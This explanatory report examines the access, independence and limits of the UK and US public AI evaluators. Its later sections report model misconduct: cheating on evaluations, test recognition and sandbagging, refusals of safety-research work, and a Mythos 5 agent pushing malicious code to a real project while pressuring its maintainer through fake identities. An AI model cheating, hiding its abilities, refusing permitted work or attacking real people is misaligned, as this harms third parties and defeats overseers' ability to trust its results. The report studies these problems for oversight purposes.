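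### How Britain lost access in autumn 2026

AISI has no legal power to make companies share models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would require legislation. Its access depends on the companies' goodwill, helped by general promises such as the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include outside evaluation. Until September 2026, Anthropic had never left AISI out of its pre-release testing.

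On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. They are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which also reports outside testing by METR, an American non-profit. About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to AISI. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) quotes the company's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" while Anthropic worked with the US government to expand access.

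The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", which did not answer the question. AISI could still have used Fable 5.1 as a customer, but the stronger safeguards would have hidden much of what it wanted to measure. OpenAI was still sharing models with AISI, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described fears that American developers were becoming more protectionist.

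On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An unnamed senior official said the administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official also said that the administration had made the request "because they're American companies", and that this was its policy for every new frontier model.

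The security reason makes some sense for a model that is good at hacking, because defenders can fix their systems before more people have it. But AISI tests models without releasing them, and it might find a flaw that the American testers miss. Testing in sequence also gives AISI less time. If a company allows ten days before a release and the American review takes seven, AISI has three.

Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Neither company had confirmed that account when the article appeared, so it is less certain than the case of Mythos 5.1.

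The Trump administration soon reversed the request, *The Telegraph* reported on 11 October. According to Butcher's summary, the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, and covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, said that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment. The next day, Narayan said publicly that AISI would keep its pre-release access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

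Anthropic said on the record that it had limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, AISI's director acknowledged that it lacked access to the model, and Narayan confirmed that AISI would have access in future. Unnamed officials described the request, the office behind it and the reasons for it, and an unnamed British official separately confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg. Stan says the White House "asked" the companies, while Butcher says it "ordered" them. It is also unclear whether Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of a government request or made the decision itself.

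AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 from its launch, which was more than three weeks before the first of the two newspaper reports. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, but 17 days is the time between the two reports. The reversal, as reported, only allows companies to share their models with AISI, so they can still refuse.

### Should access be compulsory?

A legal right of access would let an evaluator plan its work and would stop a company from opting out when it had the most to hide. It would also be fairer to cooperative companies, because under a voluntary system a developer that waits three weeks for a test may lose customers to a rival that skips it. Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit outside access unless the law requires more, because developers have strong incentives to limit it. A legal right of access might also protect employees, who could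 talk to an evaluator without wondering whether they were allowed to.

The main argument for keeping access voluntary is that the law can't compel people to be helpful. OpenAI chose to show AISI how GPT-5's safeguards worked before AISI found its jailbreaks of the model. A law could require a company to provide such details, but the company's engineers would probably be less willing to suggest where AISI should look. A company worried about penalties might send every answer through its lawyers and provide only what the law required. Those requirements could also go out of date as testing methods improve.

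This risk is real but easy to exaggerate. Staff at banks and nuclear plants still talk to inspectors who have legal powers. Companies would also have reasons to cooperate beyond the minimum, such as free expert help with their safeguards. A law could guarantee something like AL1, including 20 business days and a version of the model without safeguards, and leave deeper access to agreements. The evaluator would then still have the guaranteed access if relations with a company broke down.

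Enforcement is harder for Britain than for the EU, which already has legal powers over AI companies and a much larger market to back them up. Britain could bar a company from selling a model there until AISI had tested it, but the company might leave the British market, which would deprive British businesses and cyber defenders of the model. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British authorities could enforce rules against it more easily, but its parent company is American, as are OpenAI and Anthropic.

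A law covering models sold in Britain might not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic initially offered it only to American organisations. Parliament could avoid this by covering every version of a model if its public version is sold in Britain. That would have included Mythos 5.1, because Fable 5.1 was its public version. The law still wouldn't cover a model that a company used only inside its American offices.

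If the White House only made a request in September, a British law requiring companies to share their models might have helped, because the companies could have cited it in reply. It would have helped much less in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions. A company facing conflicting orders from the two governments would probably obey the American one, since most of its staff, computers and customers are likely to be in the United States. To test unreleased American models, Britain therefore needs a lasting agreement with the US government at least as much as power over the companies. Such an agreement could exempt AISI from export restrictions and let it test at the same time as the American centre.

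## Can a government evaluator be independent of the government?

An evaluator can have all the access it needs and still be unable to report its findings. A public evaluator is part of the state, so it can't be as independent of government as a newspaper or a university. But ministers control some public bodies much more tightly than others, and outsiders can see much of the difference in laws, budgets and published decisions.

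### What to check

Suppose that, a month before an election, AISI finds that a popular model gives useful help with making a nerve agent. The developer has just promised to build a large data centre in Britain, and ministers would rather not upset the company. Several protections affect whether the public hears about the result.

AISI's independence from a developer depends on whether the developer can punish it, for instance by withholding access to its next model. Its independence from ministers, in a narrow sense, depends on who can give its director orders. It also matters who chooses what to test, because a minister who can exclude nerve agents from testing has no need to suppress findings about them. Finally, it matters who can delay or edit a report, dismiss the director, or cut next year's budget.

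Strong independence in one area doesn't make up for weak independence in another. For example, a minister who can't edit a report but can dismiss its author can use the threat of dismissal to influence what it says.

### Three names for the American centre

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he was turning the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called CAISI "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes Lutnick's promise that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute never had the power to limit anyone, because its guidance and testing agreements were voluntary.

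The change did bring the centre closer to industry. It stayed inside NIST, which described it as companies' "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration also told the centre to study how closely Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". An evaluator free to choose its own tests might also have studied how closely American models followed American politicians' talking points.

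The third name, CAISSI, was in use by October 2026 and does not seem to have changed the centre's duties.

### Two directors gone by July

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. He started on a Monday and had left by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House pushed him out. Officials were reportedly concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

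It is reasonable to worry about a former Anthropic employee overseeing tests of Anthropic's models. A government worried about that could have kept Burns away from those tests, or not hired him. If officials objected to him because Anthropic had quarrelled with the administration, the next director would learn that the job required staying on good terms with the president.

The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months, and the department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce official as saying the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department's April statement called Fall "the next Director" and did not describe the appointment as temporary.

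NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the centre's acting head three weeks after starting his own job. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported in November that the centre still had none. An acting head who also runs a much larger agency has little time to defend the centre.

### The halt in publication

In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed the web page announcing the centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The link first led to an error message and later to the centre's site.

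On 2 June President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber-defence agency to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. According to a letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

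A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises that story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

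The halt was partial. In July CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June. It found the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. NIST also published the joint British and American study of Kimi K3 that month, and a draft guide to uplift studies in November.

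These exceptions are all either guidance or tests of Chinese models, so Americans can read their government's assessments of Chinese models but not most of what it has learned about American ones. This imbalance existed before the order.

The centre has also reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in its work on Chinese models. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, complained to Lutnick and asked for an explanation by 1 September (Khanna, 2026). Those results were among the weakest parts of the 2025 DeepSeek report, so there could be a good scientific reason to drop them, but the centre does not appear to have given one publicly.

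Budd, a Republican, had already asked the administration to let CAISI publish, partly because its work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid insecure models. Members of both parties want the reports to be public again, but they have mostly asked for more scrutiny of China's models. Neither letter would do much to protect an unwelcome finding about an American company.

### The unpublished testing framework

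Trump's June order also called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily show the government new models before release. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day. The official gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House still had not released the framework.

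Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large AI companies had read the unpublished rules, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A coalition from the left and right called for the rules to be published.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four government bodies on 1 September for information about the framework's contents, the companies taking part and its legal basis. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive is now choosing which companies may release products, without any law authorising it to do so. The White House calls the framework voluntary. Outsiders can't judge which description is more accurate without seeing the framework's text.

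The government soon produced 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything useful. The national cyber director's office later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework therefore still appears to be unpublished.

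This secrecy also makes it harder to judge CAISSI, which plays a part in the framework. If officials approved a model that CAISSI considered dangerous, outsiders would struggle to show that anyone had broken a rule.

### Closer to the White House

The White House has also become more involved in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The article also relays a report that Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the centre.

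In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press (in a story carried by ABC News) that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both stories rely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with each other.

The informality of this arrangement is worrying in itself. The centre officially answers to NIST and the commerce secretary, so if it takes instructions from somebody else, Congress could question the wrong person about a delayed report. Cairncross is also an awkward choice of supervisor, because he helped order the halt in publication and his office asked companies in September to keep new models from AISI.

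Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since officials can easily ignore a tiny unit inside a measurement agency. AISI grew out of a taskforce whose chair reported directly to the prime minister, and that support helped it recruit specialists and win companies' cooperation.

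But AISI kept publishing as it grew. CAISI has moved closer to the White House while publishing less, and its budget had not grown by November. The hopeful view would look much stronger if the centre got more staff and then published something an American developer disliked.

### Britain's change from "Safety" to "Security"

AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI. It has been part of a ministerial department since its launch, and its move to the Cabinet Office will bring it closer to the prime minister. The government can also change AISI's remit without a vote in Parliament.

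On 14 February 2025, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This focus has a practical defence, because a small body can't test for every harm, and access to secret intelligence gives it a greater advantage in testing for weapons risks than for bias in hiring software.

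Some critics objected to the loss of work on bias. AISI was also going to work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could get military AI systems approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluations free from the influence of industry partnerships.

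The critics were right that the government had narrowed the remit, but AISI has continued to work on more than weapons and crime. It has since published a large experiment on political persuasion, funded research on alignment and tested whether agents act without permission. Little public evidence supports or contradicts Khlaaf's fear about military systems.

AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks is better evidence of independence, because it was less flattering than OpenAI's description of the model. But the finding embarrassed an American company rather than the British government. A harder test would be a discovery that attackers could easily hijack an AI system the British government uses. AISI does not seem to have faced such a test in public. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

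### How companies can influence a public evaluator

Both evaluators need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for the companies that build them. A tester who still owned shares in a developer would lose money if a bad finding cut the share price. American law generally bars federal employees from official work that affects their own finances, and British civil servants need approval before taking some outside jobs. Neither rule can do much to stop a tester from judging a company's models leniently in the hope of working there later.

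Governments also want technology and investment from AI companies. On the day it renamed AISI, the British government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. These interests give ministers a reason to discourage criticism of the companies, even if AISI itself takes no money for testing.

Joint work creates a further risk, because the evaluator's partner may have ties to a developer. Scale, the company behind CAISSI's new chemistry benchmark, sold a 49% stake to Meta in 2025. Somebody with no stake in a developer should check the benchmark before the government uses it to judge Meta's models, although Meta's investment doesn't by itself make the benchmark biased.

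OpenAI has called for CAISI to be stronger. Developers may value honest testing, prefer a voluntary federal tester to binding rules, or both, so the endorsement is weak evidence of how the centre would treat OpenAI.

An evaluator completely separate from industry would lose valuable help from developers. AISI, for example, found its GPT-5 jailbreaks with OpenAI's help. A more practical safeguard would be to divide the work so that the people who negotiate access don't decide what to publish, and staff who recently worked for a developer or own shares in it don't lead tests of its models.

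### AISI and CAISSI scored on each part

In the table below, "strong" means that a binding rule protects the evaluator, "partial" means that its record or arrangements support its independence but don't guarantee it, and "weak" means that others have clear control. Neither body is rated "strong".

| Part of independence | AISI | CAISSI | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| From developers | Partial: charges no fees, but needs their goodwill | Partial: also needs goodwill, and serves as industry's contact point | Full terms of the access agreements |
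| From ministers | Weak: part of a ministerial department | Weak: White House officials reportedly help manage it | Whether ministers have ever changed a finding |
| Choice of tests | Partial: government sets the remit, AISI designs the tests | Weak: the administration has prescribed some tests | Whether officials have blocked any tests |
| Publication | Partial: publishes some critical results, but has no duty to | Weak: officials ordered a halt | How many results stay private, and when the halt will end |
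| Appointments | Weak: no law gives the director a fixed term | Weak: one director lasted four days | Grounds for dismissal, and why Fall left |
| Funding | Partial: planned budget to 2029/30, which ministers can change | Weak: yearly funding with a maximum and no minimum | Whether a bad finding has ever affected a budget |

AISI's better scores depend mostly on how ministers and staff have behaved so far, so a new government could lower several of those scores without changing the law.

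The AI Security Institute hasn't published all its test results either. When it published its 2026 results for two open Chinese models, it also cited internal testing from 2025. Readers can't tell how many other results remain private, or whether they are more alarming than the published ones.

### What should stay secret?

Officials have good reasons for some secrecy. According to Gizmodo, the halt at CAISI followed growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. A full account of how a model broke into a well-defended network could serve as instructions. Test questions and unfixed flaws in safeguards also have to stay private.

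But these reasons often apply only to certain details, or only for a while. Computer security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw privately, then publish after a set period, often 90 days. An evaluator could do the same, and publish sooner if the developer fixed the problem.

In the nerve-agent example, AISI could name the model and version, give the test dates, and say whether the safeguards were on. It could describe the result in broad terms, such as "some useful help to a trained chemist, none to a novice", and report whether the developer had fixed the problem. It would withhold the questions, the answers and any jailbreak. This would help the public far more than publishing nothing, while giving little help to a chemist trying to make the agent.

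A few results may be too sensitive even for that. The evaluator could still list the evaluation in a public register and publish a cryptographic hash of the report, which is a short code calculated from its text. Changing a single comma would produce a different hash, and nobody can realistically work back from the hash to a long report. If the government released the report ten years later, anyone could recalculate the hash to check that nobody had altered the text. This would not stop an official from softening the report before the evaluator calculated the hash.

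The White House framework is harder to defend on these grounds. Naming the participating companies and the people who make the decisions would not help anyone carry out an attack. If the large developers have already read the rules, secrecy also would not stop them from training models to score just below any threshold for a review, and they have the most to gain from doing so. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel on the case, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". She added that more openness could also prevent honest mistakes, which is a good reason to publish the rules even for people who trust the administration.

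### Which remedies would work?

Britain already combines most of the usual remedies in economic forecasting. The Office for Budget Responsibility produces the official forecasts and checks the government's spending plans against them. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 requires it to publish forecasts at least twice a year. The chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its senior members, who serve five-year terms. Outside experts must review its work at least once every five years.

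Ministers can still try to bypass such a body. In September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without asking the OBR for a forecast, so the OBR did not publish one. Parliament closed this gap in 2024 by letting the OBR produce an assessment without a request. An AI evaluator would need a similar right, because ministers could otherwise avoid an assessment by not requesting one.

Laws have given American scientific bodies less protection. AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026) reported that President Trump had fired the entire National Science Board, which is required by law. Its members serve six-year terms. The Silencing Science Tracker, a database of government restrictions on science, lists 22 dismissals on 24 April and found no official explanation. In August 2025 Trump also dismissed the commissioner of labor statistics, who had a four-year term, after a weak jobs report.

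A government can also move research under closer political control. According to *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (Graham, 2026), a new unit in the Environmental Protection Agency administrator's office has replaced the agency's formerly independent research office. The reported plan to move CAISSI's leaders to the White House looks similar.

Establishing the evaluator in law would still help. Lutnick changed the centre's name and remit by announcement, but he would have needed Congress to change duties set by statute. Fixed terms make a dismissal more noticeable, even when they don't prevent it. After the labor commissioner was dismissed, her bureau kept publishing jobs figures under an acting head, which suggests that an established publication schedule can survive the loss of a director.

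A duty to publish is therefore probably the most valuable remedy. The law could require the evaluator to publish a summary of every evaluation within 90 days, unless a named official signed a dated exemption, and to tell the legislature each year how many exemptions it had received. The evaluator should not need a minister's approval to publish. But an agency's own leaders may also block publication. According to the Silencing Science Tracker, in April 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention blocked a report on the benefits of Covid-19 vaccines.

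Developers may refuse to share unreleased models if they expect the evaluator to publish every bad result. Giving them time to fix problems before publication and describing results only in broad terms would reduce this risk, but a legal right of access to the models would work better.

Multi-year funding would make it harder to punish an evaluator for one report. It is a weaker protection, because a government can change its spending plans, and a secure budget doesn't help a director who can be dismissed at any time. It would be most useful for keeping staff and finishing long research projects.

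Outside reviewers with security clearance could read the full reports, check the methods and confirm that the public summaries match the reports. National academies could nominate reviewers so that ministers did not choose them all. It would be hard to find enough people with the right skills and clearance but no ties to a developer.

A partner evaluator in another country could do some of this work. CAISI's joint study of Kimi K3 with AISI came out about a month after the reported halt. The two governments may have published it only because it concerned a Chinese model, but joint work in general makes it hard for either government to suppress or rewrite a finding, because the other has its own copy of the evidence.

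## What can even a good evaluation fail to show?

An evaluator with full access to a model and freedom to publish whatever it likes can still miss a danger. Suppose AISI asks a model 300 times for help in making a nerve agent and never gets anything useful. One useful answer would have proved that the model can help, but getting none shows only that it rarely helps when people ask in those ways.

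*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that when a model completes a task, the evaluator has a lower bound on its ability. Failure doesn't give an equally firm upper bound, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or tool.

Reports of danger can also be wrong, for instance if a grader passes a useless answer. Other people can check such a report by reading the answer and running the test again, but if the evaluator never thought of trying an attack, there is no result for them to check.

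### What 300 clean trials prove

Let p be the chance that the model gives dangerous help in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous help in 300 of them is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

If an evaluator sees no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. For 300 trials, that limit is 1%. If the true rate were higher, the evaluator would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. But a 1% rate would still mean about 10,000 failures in a million similar uses, and the evaluator can't tell from this test whether the true rate is 1% or zero.

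Bringing the bound down to one in a million would take about three million clean trials. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy range was $168, and at that price the trials would cost about $500 million.

A single failure proves that the danger exists but gives little information about how common it is. One failure in 300 independent trials is compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

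The 1% bound is also too low if the trials are not independent. If the evaluator made 30 different requests ten times each, and the model nearly always treats the same request the same way, the 300 trials provide only about as much information as 30 independent ones. The upper bound then rises to about 10%.

### Why real use is not similar

The calculation also assumes that future uses will resemble the test. An evaluator can't draw a random sample of what people will ask a model after its release, and attackers will look for the requests that work. If one phrasing in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards, an evaluator trying 300 random phrasings has about a 0.3% chance of finding one that does. But an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly and post it online, and the failure rate among attackers could then jump from almost nothing to nearly 100%.

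Customers also give models new tools, leave them running for days and have many of them work together. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a message board. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this coordination.

Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's behavior before letting its own staff use the model widely as an agent. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the most worrying behavior appeared only during later, monitored use inside the company. Long runs on networked computers were hard to reproduce in a day.

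Testing whether a model will misbehave is especially hard. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls this a "significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what a model can do. Evaluators can tell a model to succeed at a capability test, but to test its behavior they have to create an opportunity to misbehave that the model might take.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work. A refusal doesn't show whether the model would have sabotaged the work if it had accepted, so the finding of no confirmed sabotage rests on less evidence than the number of runs suggests.

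### Models that cheat

Sometimes a model passes a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. On capture-the-flag tasks, some models searched the internet for the solution or attacked computers that were not the target, though nobody had prompted them to cheat.

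AISI used another language model as a monitor to read the full record of each run, including the reasoning and actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It then tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found, to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the cheating rates for five models, each with 475 runs.

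| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum estimates, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. If the runs are independent, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the ranking of neighbouring models is unreliable. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real. AISI found that more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, and thinks the way developers train their models matters a good deal.

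Asking the models about the cheating afterwards was not a reliable check. They did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

Successful cheating inflates a model's score. Throwing out the affected runs doesn't fully solve the problem, because the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model could have succeeded without cheating. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The American centre has faced the problem too, and Hamin and Edelman discuss it in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, on the centre's research blog.

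AISI says its staff manually review transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and that to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results. The review can't rule out undetected cheating, because reviewers can count only the cheating they catch.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use. It might also sandbag, deliberately doing worse to hide an ability.

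There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. Besides Apollo Research's results for GPT-6 Astra, Souly and colleagues found that both Claude models could tell tests from real use when asked. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent called OpenClaw had found out about AISI from inside a sealed-off test environment, despite AISI's precautions. It identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

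The evidence for deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is thinner, and most of it comes from experiments in which researchers trained models to underperform or gave them a reason to. But the shortage of confirmed cases is not very reassuring, because sandbagging is hard to detect. In an exercise that AISI published in December 2025, one team trained some models to hide their abilities and another team tried to identify them. The second team tried ten methods and could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others.

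A moderate chance of sandbagging makes a clean result much less reassuring. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the test would detect the ability 80% of the time. A clean result lowers the chance to about 17%. Now suppose that half of the dangerous models the test would have detected recognise that they are being tested and hide the ability. The test then detects only 40% of dangerous models, and a clean result lowers the chance to only about 38%.

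A model that believes it is being tested can also look worse than it is, if it attacks people only because it thinks they are fictional. AISI faced this question in practice in July 2026, in a case involving real people.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. They found that an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The agent had also used fake identities it had created to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

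The agents were taking part in AISI's comparison of two cyber ranges, with the developers' filters off and internet access on so they could download tools. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not clearly needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, because an agent also broke the limits in runs with the right instructions.

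AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the exercise's 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The 21% figure is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do the same elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and files on GitHub that later agents found and used.

AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, although some had limited effects outside the test. It said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. For example, someone who suspected the agent's code was malicious opened it only inside a secure environment.

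AISI had already had a warning in its cheating study, published on 21 July. In that study, a model facing another misconfigured and impossible task ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The unsanctioned actions against real people began four days after the study came out. AISI later acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved.

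### Did the model think the people were real?

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. According to AISI (2026), telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce how often it attacked.

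So a sincere belief that nobody could get hurt doesn't seem to explain all of the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says it thinks the setting is simulated. On this view, GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on software suppliers deserve more weight than a sceptic might give them.

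But their evidence is limited because the replays were simulations too, and a model might treat the statement that someone is real as part of the fiction.

Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the drop. Either would produce fewer attacks in a simulation, so the lower rate alone can't show which one is responsible.

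### How an evaluator can create danger

The public could not buy the version of Mythos 5 that attacked the open-source project. A public evaluator that tells an unfiltered model to hack and connects it to the internet can expose outsiders to a danger they would not otherwise face.

Private evaluators can make mistakes when setting up tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests built by one of the company's partners. The partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

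A government evaluator has two additional problems. An attack from its computers on a foreign company could look like a state operation, and its own government may have to investigate the attack. AISI said it intended to have METR do an independent review, which would help with the second problem if METR can choose its own questions.

Past incidents are also hard to find. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, from runs with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. After its own incident, AISI scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

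AISI also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most testing, after work supported by the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring evaluations as they ran. It had also changed how it designed tests and their environments, after promising in August to check that agents could solve each task by the intended route.

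These changes were sensible, but they have drawbacks. The pause covered most of September, when Anthropic and OpenAI released several new models. Restricting internet access also removes something a real attacker would have, so a model may do worse in the test than it would when used by a criminal. AISI hopes that finer controls will keep the tests mostly realistic. If they don't, the tests will be safer to run, but a clean result will be weaker evidence that a model is safe.

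### When people read a test as a safety certificate

A company can truthfully say that a government body tested its model, and customers may take this to mean that the government found it safe. AISI says it doesn't certify models, but a company doesn't have to repeat this in its advertisements. If a hospital then skips its own checks, or ministers decide they don't need safety laws, the test could leave people worse off than if nobody had run it.

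The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, raised this objection in 2024 after reviewing the research on AI evaluations and interviewing 16 experts, some of whom worked at AI companies. It concluded that evaluations were useful but not enough to establish that a model was safe. Many of the experts thought that a test could show a model to be unsafe but could never prove it safe. The institute also warned that companies could game the tests, and that results for a model might not carry over to the products built on it. Models have become far more capable since then, but that has not removed any of these problems.

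An evaluator can reduce the risk of false assurance by making narrower claims. It could write that two chemists made 300 requests over five days, with the safeguards on, and got no useful help, rather than that the model "passed". It could add that the true failure rate on similar requests might be as high as 1%, and that it had not tested a fine-tuned version. A company could still quote only the favorable findings, but a journalist or a rival could easily find the rest.

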